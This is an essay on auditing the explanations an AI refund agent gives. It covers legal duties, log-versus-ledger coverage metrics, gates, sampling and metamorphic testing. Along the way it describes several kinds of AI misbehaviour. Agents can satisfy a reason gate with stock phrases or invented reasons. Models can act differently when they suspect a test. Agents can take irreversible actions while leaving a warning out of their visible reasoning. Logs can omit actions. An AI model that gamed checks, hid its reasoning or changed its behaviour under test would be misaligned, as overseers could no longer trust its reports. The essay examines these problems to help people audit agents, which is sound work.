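The EU Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual can exist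 even when a person can do nothing to change a refusal, since it may vary data she has no control over, such as her age.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A log with an empty reason field could therefore meet this wording.

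The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the duties that now start in December 2027, and the original Act set its start date as 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a company might argue that it has no effect until the rules for those systems apply. Annex III includes models that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank's loan model would fall under both articles. An ordinary refund agent would not, and the GDPR right would cover it only if its refusals affected customers significantly.

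### The case against explaining everything

The objections to explaining every action are older than AI agents. In 2019, *Explainability Fact Sheets* asked developers to report how much computation an explanation method needs, how brief its explanations are, and how much they reveal about the model or its training data.

Logging takes little compute, but explaining all of an agent's internal computation can take too much to be practical. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every internal state it reads. At 300 tokens per state, explaining a single layer across the agent's 900-token answer would take 270,000 tokens. Anthropic considers it impractical to run the method on every token of a long transcript. A shop could reserve it for disputed cases if it had saved enough data to rerun them.

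Too many explanations can also make the useful ones harder to find. If the agent handles 1,000 requests a week with six tool calls each, explaining every call would produce 6,000 reasons, which would take almost 17 hours to read at ten seconds each. Requiring reasons for routine steps also encourages stock phrases, which an agent may then use for important decisions too. The shop can reduce the burden by showing the customer only the reason for the decision and keeping the rest for investigations.

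Privacy is harder, because a specific reason may reveal something about someone else. If the agent refuses a refund because another account at the same address has reported twelve missing parcels, giving the true reason exposes a housemate. A detailed reason can also help people cheat. Kothari and colleagues note that in content moderation, predictions should stay fixed so that people can't evade the system by altering their features. A shop's fraud check has a similar problem.

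Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A shop that keeps the full reason for an auditor and gives the customer a more general one follows the same idea. But storing a reasoning trace carries a risk, since it may contain a customer's medical reason for returning a mattress. The shop also needs a date for deleting the trace.

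## Measuring how many actions are explained

To measure its refund agent's explanation coverage, a shop has to count the refunds in a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the payment ledger. The agent's explanation log, where it stores a reason for each refund, has no entry for a refund that the agent never logged. If the shop used only the log, coverage would look like 100% whenever every entry contained a reason, even if some refunds were missing.

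### Matching the log against the ledger

Suppose the ledger lists 1,000 refunds by the agent in March, and the explanation log has 990 entries. The shop matches the entries to the refunds one by one and finds that 975 belong to a refund and 15 belong to none. The formula for coverage is:

coverage = (actions in the independent record that have a matching explanation) / (actions in the independent record)

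This gives 97.5%, so 25 refunds are unexplained. Comparing only the two totals would give 99%, because the 15 stray entries would offset 15 of the missing ones. If 60 of the matched reasons are stock phrases, such as "decided under our refund policy", only 915 refunds have a specific reason.

| What the shop divides | Result |
|---|---|
| Log entries with a reason, by all log entries | 990 / 990 = 100% |
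| Log entries, by refunds in the ledger | 990 / 1,000 = 99% |
| Refunds with a matching entry, by refunds in the ledger | 975 / 1,000 = 97.5% |
| Refunds with a specific reason, by refunds in the ledger | 915 / 1,000 = 91.5% |

The stray entries need investigating too. A payment may have failed after the agent logged its reason, or the agent may have logged a refund that it never paid. It may also have logged the wrong order number, which creates a stray entry and makes an explained refund look unexplained. Order numbers are a poor key because one order can have two partial refunds, and a single reason could count for both. It is safer for the payment system to give each refund its own number and for the log to store that number.

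The ledger also has to record who made each payment. If clerks share the agent's account and made 5 of the 25 unexplained refunds, those 5 are out of scope, and coverage is 975/995, or 98.0%.

Refusals don't appear in a payment ledger, so the shop needs another record of them, such as the requests that customers submit through its website. Suppose there were 1,400 requests in March, of which 400 ended without a refund, and the log has a reason for 340 of those 400. Coverage is 93.9% over all requests but only 85% for those that ended without a refund. The shop should report coverage separately for requests with and without a refund, so that readers can see the difference.

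### Action coverage and record fidelity

Nian and colleagues use two measures of how well a log records an agent's actions. Let *S* be the set of relevant actions. For each action *s*, *F*(*s*) is the set of fields an auditor needs to reconstruct its effect, and *G*(*s*) is the set of fields recorded for it. *C* is the set of actions with at least one recorded field.

Action Coverage Rate = |*C*| / |*S*|

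Record Fidelity = (1/|*C*|) Σ |*F*(*s*) ∩ *G*(*s*)| / |*F*(*s*)|, summed over the actions in *C*

Suppose an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct a refund: the order, the amount, the account that received the money and the time. The log covers 975 of 1,000 refunds, so the Action Coverage Rate is 97.5%. It omits the account for 195 of those 975, so Record Fidelity is (780 × 1 + 195 × 0.75)/975, or 95%.

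Neither measure is the same as explanation coverage. An auditor can reconstruct a payment without knowing the reason for it, so a log with no reasons could score 100% on Record Fidelity. The shop would have to add the reason to the required fields, and it should still report that field separately, because an average over five fields would hide its absence. Both measures also equal 100% by convention when there were no relevant actions, so the shop should publish the number of actions next to the percentage. Both also take the true list of actions, *S*, as given, so in practice somebody has to get it from an independent record.

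Missing fields can also make it impossible to tell whether an action broke a rule. Nian and colleagues therefore give a rule check three possible outcomes: comply, violate and undecidable. Suppose a shop requires a person to approve every refund above €200, but its log has no field for approvals. The rule is undecidable for every such refund, however many entries the log contains. If the shop has five rules and only this one depends on the missing field, an auditor can decide the other four, or 80%.

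### Recording before the action, and recovering what is lost

An agent that pays first and logs afterwards may crash in between, leaving the payment unrecorded. Software placed between the agent and its tools can prevent this by making the record before each call runs. Nian and colleagues built a system of this kind and tested it on 1,000 consecutive calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so customers wouldn't notice the delay.

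False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. The system flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 6,000 harmless tool calls a week would have 72 of them flagged. The system stores each call's tool, inputs, output, time and policy decision, but not the agent's reason, so the shop would still need to record that.

If a log is missing, an auditor can sometimes recover part of it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly shifts each agent's choice of words in a pattern set by a secret key. Someone with the key can later identify which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, it attributed 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most 4% for other methods.

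Even with perfect attribution, the shop would learn only which agent wrote a passage, not why the agent paid a refund. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that nobody stored and that left no trace elsewhere. If the shop asked the agent for the missing reason a month later, the agent would only produce a new explanation.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

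*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies similar verdicts to claims about many actions, such as "every refund in March has a stored reason". The claim is contradicted if the records show that a real in-scope action violated it. It is supported if there is evidence that the records capture every in-scope action, and each action conforms to the claim. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

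| Evidence about the March refunds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The ledger lists every refund, and the log has a reason for each | Supported |
| The ledger lists a refund, and a complete log has no reason for it | Contradicted |
| The only refunds without a reason date from an hour for which the shop lost its log | Undecidable |
| Every entry in the log has a reason, but there is no ledger | Undecidable |

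A single unexplained refund contradicts the claim that the agent explains every refund, but only if the log is complete for the time when the agent should have stored the reason. If the shop lost an hour of its log, and 10 of the 25 unexplained refunds date from that hour, the agent may have explained all 10. The other 15 still contradict the claim. The shop can report coverage as a range from 97.5% to 98.5%.

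The paper also recommends matching records in both directions, as financial auditors do. Checking each refund in the ledger against the log shows whether the log is complete, and finds the 25 refunds without an explanation. Checking each log entry against the ledger shows whether the logged events happened, and finds the 15 explanations without a refund.

### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

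Companies often offer tamper-evident logs as proof that their records are reliable. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. A digital signature lets others check who supplied the entries, but neither method helps detect actions the agent never logged.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes an invented case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account. An owner who holds the log's whole chain may also be able to rewrite it from the start, unless someone else has kept an earlier code to compare it with.

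*Hearsay* (2026) tested the logs written by harnesses, the software that runs an agent. In all 16 agent frameworks it audited, only the harness wrote the log. The experimenters ran 14 tasks on five harnesses, then asked language models and a panel of people to read the logs. Some readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the experimenters had made to the logs. The two readers that most often named the fault couldn't tell what a harness had left out.

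*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports a test in which experimenters inserted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log of what passed between the harness and the model, kept outside the harness, flagged all 28. A shop would still want its payment ledger to confirm payments, since a model can request one that never goes through.

### Why support needs an independent record

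*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that an auditor who reads only the agent's own records can never properly find such a claim supported. The proof assumes that the agent and its operators may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. It also assumes that they can't alter the independent record, which accurately lists whatever passes through it. For the refund agent, the argument goes like this:

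1. The auditor has only the agent's log, and every refund in it has a reason.
2. The log is what the auditor would see if those were the only refunds in March. It is also what the auditor would see if the agent had paid one more refund without explaining or logging it.
3. The claim is true in the first case and false in the second, but the auditor has the same records in both and so must give the same verdict.
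4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable".

Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed entries are the same in both cases. An independent record with a gap has the same problem. For example, if the agent can give refunds as store credit, which the payment ledger doesn't record, it could have made an unexplained refund that way.

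With only the agent's log, the auditor couldn't show that the agent met even a lower target, such as 50% coverage, because the agent might have left out any number of refunds.

The assumption that agents never invent entries is doubtful, and some of the 15 stray entries in the refund example could be inventions. The claim still fails without this assumption, because dropping it only adds ways the same log could have been produced. But the log becomes weaker evidence against the agent, because an entry with an empty reason would no longer prove that the agent had paid an unexplained refund. The auditor would have to find the payment in the ledger.

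The assumption that the independent record is accurate matters more in practice. The proof shows that such a record is necessary, but not that any second record is sufficient. If some refunds bypass the ledger, the log and the ledger can match perfectly while both omit those refunds.

### Gates that require a reason

The shop can also try to prevent gaps by putting a gate in front of the payment tool. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate as a fixed check, with no language model, that allows or rejects a proposed tool call based on the call itself and the current state of the database. If the gate rejects the call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent gets a message explaining why and can try again. A gate for explanations would reject any refund whose reason field is blank.

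The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* are fail-open, which means that if a gate crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call through. This keeps a software fault from blocking legitimate calls, but a gate that requires reasons would let unexplained refunds through whenever it was broken. The shop could hold refunds until the gate works again, or at least check the ones made during each recorded error.

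A bigger problem is that the gate only checks that the field contains text, so the agent can get past it with an invented reason or a stock phrase. With a gate in the March example, the agent might have filled all 25 gaps with "decided under our refund policy". Coverage would have risen to 100%, while the share of refunds with a specific reason stayed at 91.5%. Once a gate is in place, coverage is a poor measure of explanation quality, and the shop should track the share of specific reasons instead.

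A stricter gate can check parts of the explanation. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) describes one that compares the agent's stated action with the call it proposes and with facts held on the server. It denies the call if the stated action and the call differ in the tool, the operation or the record affected. It sends the call for review if, for example, the server has no reliable risk rating for the tool. This would stop an agent that said it was refunding one order but tried to refund another. But these checks don't cover the agent's reasons, so an agent could describe a refund correctly and still give a false reason for it.

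Gates also have no effect on calls that bypass them. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 source files. ZeroClaw has a standard component for reporting events, but 68 files wrote their log messages directly instead of using it. These messages lack a common format, which makes them harder to match against a ledger. Yu also found no structured audit trail of the agent's actions.

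Yu proposes wrapping every tool in the same code, which makes a log entry before the call, after it and after any error. Developers only have to add one line to each tool. Yu wants the trail to include why the agent acted, but the sample code stores only the time, the session, the name of the action, its stage and any error. Developers can also forget the line when they add a new tool. The shop can avoid relying on them by putting the gate in the payment system itself, which would reject any refund without the number of a stored reason. The ledger could then store that number with each payment, making it easy to match payments to reasons.

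### What agent logs contain

Many existing logs have no reasoning for most of an agent's steps. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) uses runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, to develop a method for choosing tools. It also reports how many of the steps, or tool calls, came with reasoning. These are the results for retail, where the agents handle orders, returns and exchanges.

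| Model | Steps | Steps with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 389 | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 376 | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 50.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 420 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20 | 0% |
| All seven | 1,611 | 44.1% |

A log can only contain reasoning that the provider released and the tester saved. The zeros in the table for GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models probably reflect these limits, and they don't show that the models acted without reasoning. The available reasoning can differ even between models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5 has reasoning on almost two thirds of its steps here, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) received no reasoning text from the later Claude Opus 5.5 through the service they used for *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*.

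The figures between 0% and 100% are harder to interpret. A model may reason once and then make several calls, and that one trace could explain all of them. The figures also depend on settings, since users can switch reasoning off in some models, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did with smaller versions of Qwen3.5 in some of their tests.

Kher and colleagues also kept only runs in which the agent solved the task, so the table leaves out the failures an auditor would most want explained. Still, a shop that planned to use reasoning traces as explanations would have had none for 32% of steps with GLM-5, and for even more with the other models. It would do better to require a written reason for each decision, because that doesn't depend on what the provider releases.

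### Actions without visible reasoning

A provider can't release reasoning that the model never wrote down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An earlier AISI report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how people might lose the ability to oversee AI. Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing it down grows with improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A shop that counted reasoning traces as explanations could therefore see its coverage fall after switching to a better model.

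A trace can also leave out the fact that should have stopped the agent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to take actions they couldn't undo, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. Two reservations matched, but the search returned only one, with a note that others might also match. Of the 35 older models tested this way, 29 went ahead in more than half of their runs.

The researchers then searched the text that the agents had written between seeing the note and acting. How often it mentioned the note depended heavily on the model:

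| Model | Share of runs with the action that mentioned the note |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 18% |
| MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2 Thinking, two Qwen3.5 models and gpt-oss at other settings | 2% or less |

The search looked for set patterns of words, so it may have missed some mentions. When the researchers asked separately how many reservations matched, most agents said there might be more. They could use the note when asked, but many left it out of the text they wrote before acting.

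By contrast, when the search returned one reservation and a count of two, several models cited the count in 85% to 100% of the runs in which they acted anyway. A shop could find such cases by searching its traces for the count. To find cases where the agent ignored a warning without mentioning it, the shop also has to store what each tool returned.

The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, acted much less often than the older ones. They acted in 3% to 14% of runs with the note, and never when the search returned a count of two.

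In another experiment, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a retail test. When the search returned the wrong customer first, older models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. If an agent refunded the wrong customer and logged a reason, the refund would count as explained because the ledger and the log would match.

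## How much testing is enough, and what testing cannot show

A computer can match every refund in the shop's ledger against the explanation log. But a person has to judge whether each reason is specific, and every rerun of a case costs money, so the shop has to rely on samples for much of its testing.

### When a sample contains no faults

Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 of the refund agent's decisions at random and finds a reason for every one. If the true share of missing reasons is *p*, the probability of finding none missing in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

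*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If testers check 3,000 decisions and find an explanation for every one, they can be 95% confident that the rate of missing explanations is below about 0.1%. That still allows up to about 1,000 unexplained decisions in a million. Statisticians call this approximation, three divided by the number of cases checked, the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says drug-safety specialists use the same rule when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect.

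Stricter targets soon become impractical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. Finding even one missing reason among 3,000 decisions also raises the upper limit from 0.10% to 0.16%. To bring it back to 0.10%, the auditor would have to check about 4,700 decisions in total and find no other fault.

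The rule assumes that the sample is random and that faults occur independently. But missing reasons often come in bunches, for example when the log fails for an hour, so 3,000 decisions from one quiet week are weak evidence about the whole year. The rule is unnecessary when the shop can check everything. If the agent paid 1,000 refunds in March and the shop has matched them all, it knows its coverage for March exactly. It needs the rule only to predict April, assuming April will be like March.

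### How many reruns a case needs

Similar arithmetic applies to repeat consistency. Suppose the agent refuses a request and usually says the return window has closed, but gives a different reason in 5% of runs. The probability that *n* reruns include at least one different reason is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five reruns and 64% for 20. It takes 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing a different reason.

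A pass mark for a single case is therefore unreliable. Suppose the shop requires the same reason in at least 19 of 20 runs. An agent that changes its reason in 10% of runs would still pass 39% of the time, while one that changes it in exactly 5% would fail 26% of the time. The shop will learn much more by combining results from many cases.

A test that combines results from pairs of runs must not treat each pair as a separate observation. Twenty runs make 190 pairs, but each run belongs to 19 of them, so one unusual reason produces 19 mismatches. Hwang and colleagues give the same warning about the ten pairs they got from five runs of SHAP. For an agent that gives a second reason in 5% of runs, the pairwise agreement score from 20 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Treating the 190 pairs as independent would give 0.02, making the score look about four times as precise as it is.

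### More cases or more reruns

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, examined how to divide a budget between cases and reruns. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each with two different prompts, and scored whether each program worked. With *N* cases and *R* runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

*V* = (*σ*² + *ω*/*R*) / *N*

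Here *σ*² is the variance between cases, and *ω* is the average variance between runs of the same case. Reruns reduce only the contribution from *ω*, while extra cases reduce both contributions. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed every run or failed every run, so reruns had little variation to average out. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the typical model's margin of error by only 14%.

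If a new case uses *c* times as much of the budget as a run, the best number of runs per case is √(*cω*/*σ*²). In this experiment, five runs per problem would have been best only if a new problem used about 88 times as much of the budget as a run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also found that repeating every question three times wasted much of the budget. The error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as with a planned split between questions, wordings and repeats.

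Both papers measured average accuracy, for which one run per case can be enough. Measuring repeat consistency takes at least two runs per case, because it compares the reasons given in different runs. The table shows three ways to use 2,000 runs to test an invented agent. In 80% of cases the agent always gives the same reason, and in the rest it is equally likely to give either of two reasons, so its true average agreement is 0.90.

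| Plan | Margin of error for average agreement | Chance of noticing a case with evenly split reasons | Chance of noticing a case where 5% of runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, 2 runs each | ±0.019 | 50% | 10% |
| 400 cases, 5 runs each | ±0.021 | 94% | 23% |
| 100 cases, 20 runs each | ±0.039 | Over 99% | 64% |

Five runs per case are a good compromise here, because they give almost the same precision as two and reveal nearly all the evenly split cases tested. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per case to measure the two variances, then spending the rest of the budget mainly on new cases. The shop can reserve 59-run series for the few cases where even a rare change of reason would matter, such as a customer's appeal over an expensive item.

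### Situations that the sample misses

If a situation comes up once in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of not containing it. The shop can add cases of rare types, such as gifts paid for with two cards, and report them separately from the random sample. That works only for types someone has thought of. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an explanation that never appears in the sample could be arbitrarily unfaithful.

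A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give the example of a self-driving car that avoids hitting a pedestrian only because its route planner happened to choose a safe path. They also warn that a system can in effect memorise a fixed test, and that varying the test helps only if everything relevant is varied. If the shop changed the dates and prices in its test cases but kept the same ten photographs, it wouldn't find out how the agent judges wear on other items.

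A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of those where it did not. The shop should therefore build its tests from copies of real requests.

### Testing without a reference answer

Even with a perfect sample, the auditor can't tell from the sample alone which explanations are right. Software engineers call a means of determining whether an output is correct a "test oracle", and the lack of one the "oracle problem". The shop can check the return date, but it has no reference answer for whether the date or the photograph led the refund agent to refuse.

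Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, checks how several outputs relate to one another instead of whether each is correct. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) illustrates it with squaring. A number and its negative have the same square, so a program that returns different results for 12 and −12 has a fault, even if the tester doesn't know what 12² is. A tester can apply the same method to the agent by changing a customer's name or return date and checking whether the agent's reason changes.

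A single relation can check any number of cases. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests on three models.

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) applied the idea to SHAP and LIME. They explained 16 models that predict house prices and 27 that predict wine quality, then changed one feature at a time. The table shows how often three of their five relations failed.

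| Expected relation | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Changing a feature with almost no attribution has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

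Spieker and colleagues caution that a failed test is a reason to investigate, not proof that the explanation is bad. The relation about proportions is particularly doubtful for SHAP. If an applicant's income equals the average of the background group, its SHAP value in a simple linear model is zero, even though a higher income would still raise the applicant's score. SHAP would then fail the test while correctly measuring what it is designed to measure.

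For explanations in words, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, test a language model's account of how to fix a bug. Their method has three steps:

1. Rewrite the faulty program in several ways, some of which keep the bug and some of which change it.
2. Show the model its original repair and ask how to fix each new version.
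3. Ask the model whether each new explanation also applies to the original program.

The model should answer yes if the bug is the same and no if it is different. If it breaks this pattern often enough, the method flags its original explanation as incorrect. On 1,756 human-labelled explanations, an average of 92% of the flagged explanations were incorrect, and the method found 64% of the incorrect ones.

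The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The correlation between the flags and the labels was only 0.39, which suggests that roughly three quarters of the explanations were incorrect and that flagging them at random would have been right about as often. Nguyen Tung and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may fail when a model consistently defends incorrect reasoning.

### What an outside auditor can verify

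Metamorphic tests require someone who can alter cases and run the system again. Refused loan applicants usually can't do that and can only pool the decisions and explanations they received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that these are often far too few to check the explanations.

They treat an explanation as a simple rule and the region where it should hold. For example, the bank might tell an applicant that its model refuses people with incomes under 30,000 and debts over 10,000. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and explanation for each, but can't choose the cases or look inside the model. The error of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. The auditor has to estimate how many explanations have an error above a chosen limit.

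To check a rule, the auditor needs to see other people in its region. Let *λ* be the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses, and *ε* the inaccuracy that the auditor will accept. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations that make its estimate wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than:

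*n* = *k* / (*ε* *λ*^(1 − *k*′*ε*))

Here *k* and *k*′ are constants. When *ε* is small, the number of cases needed grows almost in proportion to 1/*λ*. They also give a method that succeeds with about that rate of growth, so small regions are the main obstacle.

Regions shrink quickly as the number of input features rises. If the features are independent and a rule restricts each one to a range that includes half the population, the rule's region covers one person in 1,024 with 10 features and about one in a billion with 30. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which the cases lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear rule that applies within a ball around that case either has an error of at least one sixth or covers no more than 3^(1 − *d*) of the cases, where *d*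 is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

The theorem guarantees only that each auditing method has some model and set of explanations that are difficult for it to audit. An audit may still succeed, for example when a bank's rule uses two features and covers thousands of applicants. The theorem doesn't apply to SHAP, because SHAP doesn't state the region where its explanations hold. Passing an audit proves little by itself. A rule that applies only to one applicant has no error, but she learns only that the bank refused her.

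Later work supports the result. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that predict one outcome for a whole region, and gives nearly exact limits on the number of cases needed. That number can be very large when there are many small, separate regions. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that a SHAP explanation of a decision tree does not necessarily reduce the complexity of the set of trees that could have produced it, unless the auditor already knows that the tree is shallow. The paper suggests that companies should also disclose how simple their model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds for similar cases.

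The auditor could also get more access. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider this the only way forward, since an auditor who can query the model freely can create as many cases in a region as needed. *ExpProof* (2025) offers a cryptographic method for companies that want to keep their model secret. The bank commits to one model and proves that it computed each explanation from that model by the stated method. This would stop the bank from inventing explanations, but it could still use a model built to make LIME's explanations look harmless, because it would be running LIME correctly on that model.

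### When the scores become targets

When developers have to raise both coverage and repeat consistency, improving one can worsen the other. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions and leaves 100 difficult ones unexplained, half of them refusals. If the shop demands a reason for every decision, the agent may invent reasons for these cases, and the invented reasons are likely to vary between runs. If the shop then demands consistency, the easiest solution is a stock phrase. The table shows how this could affect the scores, including the score for the converse condition, that cases with the same explanation receive the same decision.

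| How the agent handles the 100 difficult cases | Coverage | Repeat consistency | Converse condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the reason blank | 90% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Invents a reason that fits the decision | 100% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Writes "decided under our refund policy" | 100% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Writes "refused under our policy" or "granted under our policy" | 100% | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The agent with two stock phrases matches or beats the others on every score, although its explanations for those 100 cases only repeat the decision. The converse condition detects an agent that uses one phrase for both grants and refusals, but not one that uses a separate phrase for each. The first version is more useful to the shop because its blanks at least show which decisions it can't explain.

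These figures are invented, but developers have seen part of the pattern in practice. When Pres and colleagues rewarded a model for agreement between its stated principles and its behaviour, it often settled on the principle "be safe" for every situation. The shop can discourage such shortcuts by also scoring whether reasons are specific and whether they change when the facts change. It should also hide the test cases from the developers and replace them regularly.

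### A test plan for the refund agent

In the earlier March example, the log had a reason for 975 refunds and for 340 requests that ended without a refund. The shop could test the agent as follows:

1. **Coverage.** Match all the requests against the log using independent records, which gives 93.9%. Then have a person read 300 of the reasons, chosen at random, and count how many are specific.
2. **Repeat consistency.** Run 400 cases five times each, with 300 chosen at random and 100 from rare or expensive types. Calculate the agreement score for each case, then average the random cases and the special ones separately. Run ten especially important cases 59 times each.
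3. **Converse condition.** Sort the 1,315 reasons into classes and calculate how often requests with the same reason had the same outcome. A single stock phrase would score 0.62 on this mix of outcomes, so the agent has to do much better than that.
4. **Changed facts.** Take 30 cases and run each one ten times unaltered, ten times without the fact that the agent cited and ten times with an irrelevant change, then compare the reasons.

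This comes to 3,490 runs. Each score guards against a different fault, and each has a weakness that another score can partly cover.

| Score | What it guards against | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Decisions without a reason, including ones the agent never logged | Invented reasons and stock phrases |
| Share of specific reasons | Stock phrases | Specific reasons that are false |
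| Repeat consistency | Reasons that depend on chance | A stock phrase, or the same false reason every time |
| Converse condition | One reason for both grants and refusals | Separate stock phrases for grants and refusals |
| Changed facts | Reasons that don't depend on the facts they cite | A false reason that changes along with the facts |

The shop should set a pass mark for each score before testing. It shouldn't average the scores, because perfect coverage would then offset inconsistent reasons. The shop also has to allow for making several claims at once, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the permitted chance of error among them. If the shop wants 95% confidence in five limits together, it needs 99% confidence in each. If it then finds no vague reasons among the 300, it can conclude that their true share is below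 about 1.5%, rather than the 1.0% that the rule of three gives for a single claim.

The results apply only to the version the shop tested. After each change to the model, the instructions or the refund policy, the shop should repeat the plan, or at least check a fresh random sample. If an update made 5% of the agent's reasons vague, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one vague reason.
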